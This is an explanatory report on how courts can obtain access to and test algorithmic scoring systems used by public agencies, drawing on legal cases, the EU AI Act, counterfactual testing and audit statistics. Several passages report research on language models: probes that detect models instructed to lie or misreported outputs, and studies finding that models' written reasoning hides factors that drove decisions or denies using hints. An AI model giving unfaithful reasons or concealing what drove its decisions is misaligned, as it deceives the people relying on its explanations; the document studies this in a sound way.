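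After reading the file, the judge may still have questions that no document can answer, such as whether the model treats women differently from men with the same history. The judge can then order the agency to run tests and report the results, or appoint an expert to run them. If the model must stay secret, the expert can work under a duty of confidentiality and the claimant can still see the results. Before the tests begin, the claimant's side should also be able to propose what to test, because the claimant may know about a mistake or an unusual circumstance that neither the judge nor the agency would think to look for.

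## What does access to the model add?

The benefits agency's documents may not show whether its model treats women differently from men with the same history. To find out, somebody has to query the model or look inside it. Operators tend to resist this, since access can expose trade secrets or people's personal data. A judge therefore needs to know how much access the legal question requires, and the deepest access is not always the most useful.

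### Six levels of access

Auditors have black-box access if they can submit inputs to a model and see only its outputs. With white-box access they can also inspect its weights, which are the same for every claimant, and its activations, which are the numbers each unit of the network produces while calculating one claimant's score. A court can also order an agency to hand over related material, such as the source code or the training data.

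| Level of access | What it can help a court decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Legal basis and proportionality: which data the agency used, what it wanted the model to predict and how the model did in tests | Whether the documents are accurate |
| Source code | Whether written rules match the statute or, for a learned system, whether the program prepares data and calculates scores as documented | What the model learned |
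| Black-box queries, answered only with "flagged" or "not flagged" | Discrimination: whether the model flags one group more often | Whether the flagged people had broken a rule, and why the model flagged them |
| Output scores | Reasons: how far a claimant was above the cut-off, and how much a change in her details moves her score | Whether that detail is a good ground for suspicion |
| Weights and activations | Whether the operator reported the outputs truthfully, and how the model calculated them | A reason that a person can follow |
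| Training data | Discrimination and proportionality: missing groups, wrong labels, prejudiced remarks | How these flaws affected the model |

Disclosing scores as well as flags places little burden on the agency and may help the claimant a lot. Suppose the agency refers everyone who scores above 0.80. An expert who sees only flags cannot distinguish the claimant, at 0.83, from someone at 0.99. With the scores, he can see that she scored just above the cut-off, and that correcting one wrong entry in her file might have kept her below it.

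Training data comes last in the table, but it can be easier to understand than the weights. Anyone who counted the people in each age group in Rotterdam's data would have noticed the shortage of young people.

Access to the model does little to settle whether its use was foreseeable, or whether the agency was right to cut the claimant's payments.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists black-box access, which only allows queries, as typical for external researchers and civil society groups, and partial or full access to internals as typical for regulators. A court can overrule an operator's refusal to give access, but it still has to decide what access to order.

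### An experiment on access, data and computing power

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes a sweeping claim in its title. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how the value of access varies with the auditor's task.

The researchers used small neural networks, called probes, as stand-ins for auditors. Each probe took information about a model as input and produced an answer to one question about it. The researchers varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe, and ran every combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's final prediction. Higher levels added the raw score behind the prediction, and then the activations, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

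In one task, which resembled a discrimination claim, the probes estimated a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model flags 15 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, the gap is 0.05. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and allowed the probes between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries cut the average error of the larger probes by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

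Goyal and colleagues explain that the outputs are enough to measure the gap, because it is a difference between two averages of outputs. The main limit is how many outputs the auditor has. Even 100 queries are few for a court case. If a model flags about 10 percent of people in both groups, a sample of 50 from each can easily show a gap of six percentage points by chance. With 10,000 from each group, the gap due to chance is typically only about 0.4 points. The benefits agency already scores all its claimants, so it could supply the larger sample with little extra work and without revealing the model's weights.

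However, the fairness gap only measures how often the model flags each group. A court also needs the results of the agency's investigations to find out whether the model *wrongly* flags one group more often, as Amsterdam's pilot did with women. No level of access to the model provides those results.

An auditor who sends queries to an operator also has to trust the answers. Another task tested whether the probes could detect when a developer had misreported a model's output. The measure of success was the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

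Probes given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which is better than guessing but would be weak evidence in court.

An expert with the model file can run it and compare the results with what the agency reported, which gives a court a better option than a statistical detector. This is a good argument for ordering access to the weights even where outputs could answer the discrimination question, though the expert would still need proof that the file is the model the agency used.

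Goyal and colleagues also tested lie-detecting probes on four large language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probes had to identify the lies. With 3,000 examples but no activations, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90. Activations from one layer raised this to 0.98, and further layers added little.

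With full access and the most examples, the probes' average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, the probes for two of the four models did no better than chance. Extra examples usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, and deeper access did the same for some kinds of lie. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned peculiarities of the lies they trained on.

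The benefits agency's model produces a number, so it cannot lie in this sense. The result would matter if the agency also used a language model to write its decision letters and offered a lie detector's output as proof that the reasons in them were honest. In that case, the judge should ask whether anyone has tested the detector on statements of that kind.

The exact figures may not apply to a real case. The models in the fairness and misreporting tasks had about 800 weights and only five inputs, compared with 315 inputs for Rotterdam's model, and they were trained on synthetic data. The probes were also trained on more than a thousand models with known answers, whereas a court usually has only one model and does not know the right answer for it. The experiment did not test access to documentation, code or training data. The finding about fairness gaps probably still holds for much larger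 models, because it follows mostly from arithmetic.

### Source code in a murder case

Two of the best-known orders for access concerned programs with human-written logic. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey considered DNA software that linked a defendant to a fatal shooting. Some of the DNA samples did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its program, TrueAllele, compares the probability that a suspect contributed to a sample with the probability that an unrelated person did.

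Pickett's lawyers wanted the source code to challenge the program at a hearing on whether its science was generally accepted. Cybergenetics replied that the code was a trade secret and that more than thirty validation studies and publications were enough. Its co-founder added that the code had about 170,000 lines and that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

The court was not persuaded, noting that nobody outside the company had checked whether the software correctly carried out its own method. It held that the defence could have the code under a protective order, along with design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. A defendant must first show a particular need for such material. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including support from experts), how specific it is, how to protect the company's intellectual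 property, and any other relevant facts.

There was good reason to think that reading the code might reveal faults. New York City's medical examiner had used a similar program, FST, in thousands of prosecutions before a review of its code showed that it did not work as intended. The judges also cited coding errors in a competing program, STRmix. Its maker, STRmix (2021), says that the briefs to the court contained some incorrect information about the program.

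As the court described it, TrueAllele used a mathematical model and parameters that programmers had built into the software, not ones the system had learned, so a mistake in the method could show up in the code. The code for the benefits agency's neural network might help the claimant by revealing that the program confuses two columns of data or treats a missing entry as zero, but it would not show what the model had learned.

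### How COMPAS treats youth

*Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a parole case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, is closer to the imagined dispute. It concerns people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as minors. The state's parole board must consider risk scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe. One plaintiff, convicted at thirteen, had a high score for violent crime, and by the time he was twenty-six the board had refused him parole three times. The plaintiffs argued that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against them, and that relying on it denied them the meaningful chance of release that the Constitution requires.

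Northpointe had already disclosed that COMPAS used age, but the plaintiffs also needed to know how much weight age carried and in which direction. In February 2021, the court ordered the company to produce the regression models for two scores, which predict new offences and new violent offences. The company also had to produce the data it had used to create the models, which consisted of records on offenders from several jurisdictions. COMPAS was therefore a learned system, but probably a readable one, since an expert with the regression models could look up how the formula treated age.

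Only certain lawyers and approved experts could see the material, and the lawyers could not understand it without help. They chose Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who had tried to work out what was inside COMPAS and had said Northpointe should go out of business. Northpointe said giving her access would threaten its existence. The court found her remarks troubling but let her see the material because she had never worked for a competitor, had agreed under oath to obey the protective orders and would damage her career if she broke them.

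The order has not yet led to a ruling on whether the board's use of COMPAS is lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online record, *Flores v. Stanford* is ongoing, and the parties were in mediation as of May 2023.

### What a protective order should allow

A protective order limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. It lets the claimant's side test a system without making it public, but overly strict terms can make the test impossible. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics at first offered to let an expert read the code at a time and place it chose, under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes. Breaking the terms carried an automatic fine of $1,000,000. The defence's expert objected that under these terms he could not run the code or email specialists in other fields. The defence proposed that he work on a stand-alone computer, use whatever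 software he needed and take screenshots of relevant lines, with the material filed under seal.

The order in *Flores* also restricted Rudin to a paper version of the material, which she could not copy, scan or "manipulate". She had to destroy her notes at the end of the case. Paper is fine for a regression with a page of coefficients but poor for a dataset, because an expert needs a computer to count and compare the records. It would be useless for a network with 1.3 million weights.

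A court that orders access to a learned system should therefore let the expert run the model and analyse the data, perhaps on a secure machine at the agency's offices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar in *Frontier AI Auditing* for audits of leading AI companies, where part of an auditing team could see certain information on site under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. This arrangement protects the operator's secrets and could still work well, as long as the experts can run their own tests there.

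### The BOSCO ruling in Spain

Spain's Supreme Court went further and ordered the government to give an outside organisation the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bills. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), published by a group that campaigns for free software, describes the complaint of a widowed pensioner. BOSCO had rejected her application because of her income, although her status entitled her to the discount whatever her income.

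Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, suspected that the program was faulty. It first demanded the code in 2018, according to Civio (2025). Spain's transparency authority granted Civio the program's technical specification and test results, but not the code.

The Supreme Court's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), records why two lower courts had upheld the refusal. They cited intellectual property and the security risk that an attacker who studied the code could find a way into connected tax and social security databases. The second court also agreed with the government that BOSCO was only a tool. In its view, judges could check the legality of each decision without knowing how the tool worked.

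Inspecting the code could expose a fault that no single lawsuit would reveal. A judge can decide whether one pensioner was entitled to the discount, but many people who are wrongly refused a small benefit will never go to court, and a faulty program repeats its mistake in every similar case.

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. According to FSFE's summary of the judgment, the state may not automatically refuse disclosure on grounds of intellectual property or security. It must weigh these against the public interest in checking a system that affects social rights. The judges added that openness can improve security, because outsiders may spot weaknesses the authorities have missed. Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025.

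BOSCO checks legal conditions that people wrote down, so the code was the right thing to request. Civio had offered to accept only the part that makes the decision, which it could compare with the criteria in the law. A neural network has no part that can be compared with the law in this way. If a court ordered the benefits agency to release only its source code, the agency could comply and still withhold the weights. Publishing the weights would also carry a greater risk of evasion, since anyone could use them to work out which false details would lower a score.

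### Bias tests that stay private

Claimants do not always get the evidence they need most. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that AI screening tools from Workday, a software company, disadvantage people who are African American, disabled or over forty. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected both.

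The judge also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' data on job applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. She did order Workday to produce equal-opportunity documents about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools itself.

Goyal and colleagues' results on fairness gaps suggest that, for a discrimination claim, applicant data may be more useful than examining the inside of the model. A benefits agency would struggle to deny that it controls its own claimants' records. But it could ask its lawyers to run its bias tests and then claim privilege, which is how Maatman and colleagues advise companies to organise such testing. Whether this would succeed depends on national law. A court could avoid this problem by ordering new tests on the agency's records.

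### The authorities' powers under the AI Act

In the EU, a regulator may be able to obtain material that a claimant cannot. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the national bodies that enforce the Act, called market surveillance authorities, can demand that the developer of a high-risk system give them full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires it. The benefits agency's model may count as high-risk, and the agency itself may be the developer.

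Article 74 makes source code a last resort. An authority must give reasons for requesting it and need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must also have exhausted the checks it can make with the data and documents, or found them insufficient. Starting with data and documents suits learned systems, whose data usually reveal more than their code. But the article does not mention weights, so a developer could dispute whether "source code" includes them.

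Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's information is not enough to show that the developer complies with the Act. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The benefits agency's scoring model does only one job, so Article 92 would not cover it.

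The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and Article 74 formally applies from the same date. But until the postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027, an authority that obtained access to a benefits model would have little to check it against.

Neither article gives the claimant or the judge access, and the authorities must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. A court would need other rules to obtain an authority's findings. Those findings might also cover only whether the developer followed the AI Act, not whether the agency had a lawful reason to investigate this claimant.

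## What can counterfactual tests prove?

Once a judge has secured access to the benefits agency's model, an expert can run a counterfactual test by changing a detail in a claimant's file and rerunning the model to see whether the result changes. The test doesn't require the model's weights, and anyone can understand the outcome. But people also use "counterfactual" for two other kinds of question, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

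### Three questions about one claimant

Suppose the agency uses the small regression described earlier and refers everyone who scores above 0.40. A foreign national who moved house this year and missed two appointments scores 0.45. If an expert changes only her nationality, she still scores 0.45, because the regression has no input for nationality.

Her lawyer could instead ask for the smallest change that would have kept her below the cut-off. With one missed appointment instead of two, she would have scored 0.33. This is the kind of counterfactual explanation that the EU judges suggested in paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for it into a calculation:

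min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the claimant's real data, x′ is the changed data, f(x′) is the model's score for the changed data and y′ is the score she wanted. The first part of the formula penalises missing that score, and the second penalises straying far from her real data. In practice, the program keeps raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance like this:

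d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much people typically differ on an input. Dividing a change in an input by that input's MAD makes the change count for less if people vary widely on it. Measuring distance this way also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The lawyer might also ask what would have happened if the claimant had been a citizen all along. Perhaps landlords give foreigners short leases, and as a citizen she would not have had to move. Her score would then have been 0.27. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a fair prediction as one that would stay the same in such a world:

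P(Ŷ(A ← a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, A the person's group and X the rest of her data. The left side is the chance of result y with her actual group a, and the right side is the chance if her group had been a′. To calculate the right side, an analyst infers background facts about her that do not depend on her group. He then changes the group, works out what else would have changed as a result, such as her house moves, and runs the prediction on the new data.

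This requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about what influences what. The agency's weights contain no information about landlords, so an expert has to get the assumptions from elsewhere. The agency's expert may well make different ones, and a judge would have to hear evidence about the housing market before deciding which expert to believe.

Under some causal assumptions, a model can also be unfair because it leaves a characteristic out. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer ignores ethnicity, it overcharges members of that group. In a simple linear model, including ethnicity corrects the price.

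### Changing nationality in 1,000 files

Suppose the agency uses its neural network, and nationality is one of the inputs. An expert draws the files of 1,000 foreign nationals at random, changes only the nationality field and runs the model again. The outcome changes for 38 people, of whom 30 come off the list for investigation and 8 are added to it.

Because the model is frozen, each of the 38 changes proves that the nationality field made the difference for that person, given everything else in her file. For the 30 people, this is strong evidence of direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Wachter and colleagues note that the law sometimes permits the use of such a characteristic, so this evidence may not settle the case.

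The expert can use McNemar's test to check whether the model disadvantages foreign nationals in general. The test compares the 30 changes in one direction with the 8 in the other. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) uses it to test the effect of race on predictions of reoffending. If nationality had no overall effect, the changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 8 would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tries.

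If 19 decisions changed in each direction, the test would show no disadvantage to the group, yet nationality would still have determined the outcome of 38 cases. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) argues that a person can challenge such a decision even if the model treats the groups equally on average. That seems right for a claim of direct discrimination, because favouring another foreigner does not undo the claimant's unfavourable treatment.

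### Why zero changes do not rule out discrimination

If none of the 1,000 outcomes changes, the agency's model may still discriminate. A model with no nationality field always passes this test, even if it relies on a proxy for nationality.

For example, the model might flag 20 percent of claimants in one postcode area and 5 percent elsewhere. If two-thirds of foreign nationals and one-third of citizens live in that area, the model flags 15 percent of foreign nationals (two-thirds of 20 plus one-third of 5) and 10 percent of citizens. Changing the nationality field would not change any of the results.

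This may be indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that EU law allows such a rule if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The agency therefore has to justify the gap, but the gap does not prove that the agency broke the law.

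Holstege and colleagues studied a system that the Dutch education agency used from 2012 to 2023 to score students who received a grant for living away from their parents, in order to find those who still lived at home. The system used only their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. The study sorted about 215,000 students from 2014 into three clusters. In one, the system rated 50 percent of students as high risk, and an estimated 41 percent had a non-European migration background. In another, it rated 3 percent as high risk, and an estimated 10 percent had such a background. In 2024, the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

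No expert could have found this by changing a student's origin in the file, because the system did not use origin. The system was also a simple points scheme that anyone could read, so opacity was not the problem.

Removing an obvious proxy may not be enough either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam left nationality and postcodes out of its welfare model, yet the first version still wrongly flagged non-citizens more often.

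Changing the proxies as well can make the test more sensitive. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that sets a job applicant's protected characteristics and close proxies for them to a privileged baseline, keeps skills and experience fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. The method requires only the ability to query the system.

The method can detect reliance on postcodes, but someone has to decide which inputs count as proxies. A claimant might miss appointments out of carelessness, or because the letter was in a language they can't read. The choice of baseline also affects the size of the result. In the postcode example, moving every foreign national's file out of the area would cut their flag rate from 15 to 5 percent, which suggests a disadvantage of ten points. The actual gap between foreign nationals and citizens is five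 points, because many citizens live in the area too.

### How many people does a comparison need?

A court can measure indirect discrimination by comparing how often the model flags each group. If it sees only a sample, it also needs to know whether a gap could be due to chance. To detect a difference between 10 and 15 percent, the expert needs about 686 people from each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² / 0.05² ≈ 686

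The 0.125 is the average of the two rates, and the 0.05 is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, so if there were no real difference, the expert would wrongly report one in 5 percent of samples. The 0.842 gives the comparison 80 percent power, so if the true rates are 10 and 15 percent, four out of five samples of this size will show a significant difference. Smaller samples are less likely to show it, so an agency that compares 100 people from each group and finds "no significant difference" has shown very little. Smaller gaps need much larger samples. For rates of 10 and 12 percent, the expert would need about 3,840 people from each group.

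This arithmetic fits Goyal and colleagues' finding about extra queries. If the agency supplies results for all its claimants, the flag rates for those people have no sampling error.

Comparing *wrongful* flags also requires investigation results, which are scarcer. If the model flags 10 percent of one group and 15 percent of the other, a sample of 686 people from each includes only about 69 and 103 flagged people. In the Dutch student case, only 3,179 students had been through a manual review, so Holstege and colleagues compared who got a high-risk rating without assessing whether the ratings were deserved.

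The agency may not know which group people belong to. EU data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, although the AI Act allows the use of such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Some analysts infer race from other information, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that this can hide real gaps or produce false ones. It recommends treating the results as diagnostic rather than definitive.

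The Dutch researchers used national statistics on the origins of students with each combination of education, age and distance. Their clustering method needs no data on origin, because it looks for clusters of people whom a system treats very differently from the rest. People must then work out whether a cluster corresponds to a protected group and whether there is a good reason for the difference. A court could order a similar comparison without learning any individual's ethnicity.

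### No failures in 300 tests

An agency may say that it tested 300 claimants and that changing their nationality never altered the result. If the change would alter the result for a share p of all claimants, the chance that 300 random claimants all pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is 0.0099, so an expert can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 1 percent. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which puts it at roughly 3/n after n tests without a failure.

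In an agency with 200,000 claimants, 1 percent is 2,000 people, so 300 clean tests offer limited reassurance. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit would fall to 0.1 percent. Since a scoring model takes little time to run, the agency has no good reason to stop at 300. The rule is more useful when a person has to read and judge each result, such as a decision letter.

The rule also requires independent tests on randomly chosen claimants, so 300 slightly different copies of one file don't qualify. Even a proper sample can miss a small group entirely. If a group makes up 0.5 percent of claimants, 300 random files have a 22 percent chance of containing none of its members. Testers also miss problems they don't check for. Reporters who examined Amsterdam's pilot found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked.

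Some effects appear only when several inputs change together. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant who would still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex were changed, but would have got an interview as a white man. Five characteristics with two values each give 31 altered versions of every file. Huang and Grote worry about the burden of giving all these results to each applicant, but an expert with access to the model should be able to manage the 31,000 runs needed for 1,000 files. Searching all the inputs for unexpected combinations is harder, because a model with 315 inputs, like Rotterdam's, has 49,455 possible pairs.

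Altered files can also describe people who could not exist. If an expert changes a claimant's age from 60 to 25 and leaves 35 years of employment in the file, the new score is weak evidence of how the model treats real 25-year-olds. Wachter and colleagues had this problem when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a simpler distance measure than the one above, their program produced altered files with grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. It also treated race as a number that could be 0.3.

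### What a result proves on each legal question

A counterfactual test is most useful where the legal question is whether a particular fact made a difference.

| Legal question | What a test can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | That the model relied on a field the law forbids | Whether the law allows the scoring at all |
| Foreseeability | Almost nothing | What claimants could have learned from the published rules |
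| Proportionality | How many fewer people the agency would investigate with a higher cut-off | How much fraud it would miss, and whether the intrusion is worth it |
| Discrimination | That a protected characteristic changed particular results | Effects through correlated data, and any justification |
| Reasons | That a certain fact made a difference to the claimant's result | Whether the fact is a good reason, and which other facts also mattered |
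| Correctness | That a mistake in her file changed her result | Whether she broke a rule |

In the British case, the assurance that nationality is not a risk factor could be checked by changing any nationality field, but checking the words "or similar" would require comparing flag rates.

### Several true explanations

A counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out what the claimant most needs to know. In the law school experiment, the model's predictions depended on race. Two Black students with low predicted grades were told that their predicted grades would have been average if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. The explanations for three white students mentioned only the exam. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, and they consider large-scale statistics a better way to find systematic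 bias.

The explanation for the same student and model can also change with the distance measure. For one of the Black students, the simpler measure produced an explanation that raised her grade average from 3.3 to an impossible 5.3. The measure based on typical differences produced one that left her grades unchanged and raised her exam score from 28 to 33.5.

An operator can therefore choose which true explanation to give. The benefits agency could tell the claimant that she would have avoided referral with one fewer missed appointment, and not mention that she would also have avoided it if she hadn't moved house. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows what to ask. They limit the number because unrestricted queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. In a court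 case, an expert under a duty of confidentiality could ask far more questions.

For simple mistakes, Huang and Grote recommend showing people the data and asking whether it is correct. If the agency's records wrongly show two missed appointments, an explanation about moving house will not reveal the error.

### Can an explanation show that the decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common kinds of explanation cannot show this. Suppose the agency tells a claimant that the model would not have flagged her if her rent had been €5 lower. She may reasonably object that €5 should make no difference. Even if she is right, this proves only that the model is wrong about either her or the person with the lower rent. Perhaps the agency should have investigated that person too. Any cut-off will separate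 some people who are nearly identical, and sometimes the law intends this, as when a bank may lend to someone aged 18 but not 17.

Feature-attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score, give even weaker evidence. LIME, a popular method, makes many small changes to a person's data and fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores. If the formula shows that keeping an appointment raised the claimant's score, something seems to be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model's estimate must then be inaccurate for somebody similar to her, but the model may still have put the claimant herself on the correct side of the cut-off.

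They reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that almost guarantee the same outcome for similar people. They also doubt that a counterfactual version of Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs, can reliably detect even nearby errors, because it relies on predictions for people very unlike the claimant. They expect the conclusion to hold for other methods too, though they have not examined every one.

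The argument concerns whether the model estimated a person's risk correctly. It does not weaken the test in which changing only nationality altered the result, because a decision can be discriminatory even if the estimate was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues also ask what would be enough to reverse a decision, whereas Huang and Grote are concerned with reopening it. An odd explanation can give a judge good reason to look more closely even if it is not a reason to rule for the claimant.

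Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. These include mistakes in the person's data that change the result when corrected, and relevant information that the model did not use, such as a lease showing that the supposed partner lives elsewhere.

The third is disagreement between equally good models, which is found by changing the model instead of the claimant's file. The agency could train 100 versions of its network on the same data and to the same standard of accuracy, each starting from different random weights. Suppose 70 versions flag the claimant and 30 do not. Whichever answer her data support, at least 30 versions are wrong about her. If the agency has no reason to prefer the version it used, there was at least a 30 percent chance that it would pick one that misjudged her.

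This shows a court how unstable the score is, not whether she has an undeclared partner. It may also bear on whether the decision was arbitrary, since it would be hard to say the agency had a reason to investigate her if the outcome depended on the random numbers at the start of training. Retraining takes little compute for a model of this size but could be a serious burden for a very large one.

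### When a language model writes the reasons

An agency could avoid unexplained scores by having a language model read each file, recommend whether to investigate and write reasons for the recommendation. A judge might find these reasons easy to follow, but they may not be what produced the recommendation.

Language models are also harder to test because they can give different answers to the same file. If a model recommends an investigation half the time, two runs on an unchanged file will disagree half the time. So if the outcome changes once after the expert alters the nationality, that doesn't prove the nationality caused the change. The expert should run both versions of the file many times, or test many files and see whether the outcomes change mainly in one direction, since random changes should go about equally in both.

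Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, took the second approach with seven language models from 2025. The models decided whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. For each factor they tested, the researchers created paired versions of the applications, applied McNemar's test to the decisions that changed and checked whether the models' written reasoning cited the factor.

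In one loan test, researchers varied a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other. In hiring, several models also slightly favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black people, usually by about three to five percentage points, without citing gender or race as a reason.

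The models did not always leave such factors out of their reasoning. In most of the combinations of model and factor where Arcuschin and colleagues reported no hidden bias, they had excluded the factor because the model cited it. They counted a factor as hidden if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of changed decisions. They used other language models to check the reasoning and to write the variations, some of which were unlikely, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia. The effects were small, so a judge could not conclude from the loan test that religion had decided any one application.

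Other research has reached similar conclusions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which reasoning models used hints in a question to reach their answers but explicitly denied seeing any. A court can test a stated reason with a method described in *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent. An expert changes the facts the model cited as decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If a letter gives three missed appointments as the reason for an investigation, the expert can delete them from the file and rerun the model several times. If the model still recommends an investigation just as often, the appointments weren't decisive, although they might have been one of several sufficient reasons.

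Asking the model which changes would have altered its decision is less reliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that language models readily suggest changes that would alter their decisions, but these tend to be much larger than necessary. A claimant learns little from being told that the model would have decided in her favor if nothing in her file had counted against her. When models try to suggest small changes, the suggestions can be misleading, and prompting the models to predict their own answers first does not significantly help.

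## When can a court rely on an expert audit?

Few judges can run or check a counterfactual test, so a court will usually depend on an audit, in which someone outside the team that built a system examines it against stated criteria. Even a careful and honest audit doesn't help the court if it examines something that isn't at issue in the case.

### The rejected reports in the London case

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged London's facial recognition policy by judicial review, a procedure for checking whether a public body has acted lawfully. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), they wanted to rely on reports by an expert, Professor Utley, about the technology's geographical reach and effectiveness. The claimants argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. The judges refused permission to use the reports because they did not help to decide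 this and were therefore not reasonably required. They added that irrelevant evidence wastes the court's time.

The judges seem to have given slightly too little weight to the evidence of where the cameras could go, since the claimants had complained about busy places. But even complete evidence would have proved little, because the judges held that a broad power can be lawful.

Much of Carlo's own evidence failed too, because the judges found that she had taken on the role of an advocate. They accepted that she had experience of watching police use the cameras, but excluded large parts of her statements or gave them no weight. This is a problem for campaign groups, which may know more about a secretive system than any neutral expert does. They would do better to testify about what they observed and leave the conclusions to someone else.

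The same reports might have been useful if the claimants had argued that the surveillance was disproportionate, because a court can hardly judge proportionality without some idea of how well the surveillance works. The imagined benefits claimant should therefore choose her legal argument before she chooses an expert. If she argues that the agency's published policy is too vague, she may need no audit. If she argues that the model wrongly flags women more often than men, she needs a statistician and the results of past investigations. If she argues that the agency had no good reason to visit her home, an expert should tell the court whether anyone can explain intelligibly why she scored 0.83. A report certifying that the model is accurate overall would not settle any of these complaints.

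### Four kinds of examiner

| Examiner | Independence | Access | Cost | The other side's chance to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party's expert | Low: one side chooses and pays | Whatever the operator offers or the court orders | Falls on that party, at least at first | Good: questioning in court and a rival expert |
| A court-appointed expert | High | Whatever the court orders | Falls on the parties or the public | Good only if both sides can comment before the expert finishes |
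| A regulator | Usually high, though the government may control its budget | Often strong legal powers | Public | Weak: the claimant may have no part in the inquiry |
| A standing oversight body | Usually high, with the same caveat | Can be permanent and include secret material | Public, but spread over many cases | Weakest where the system is secret |

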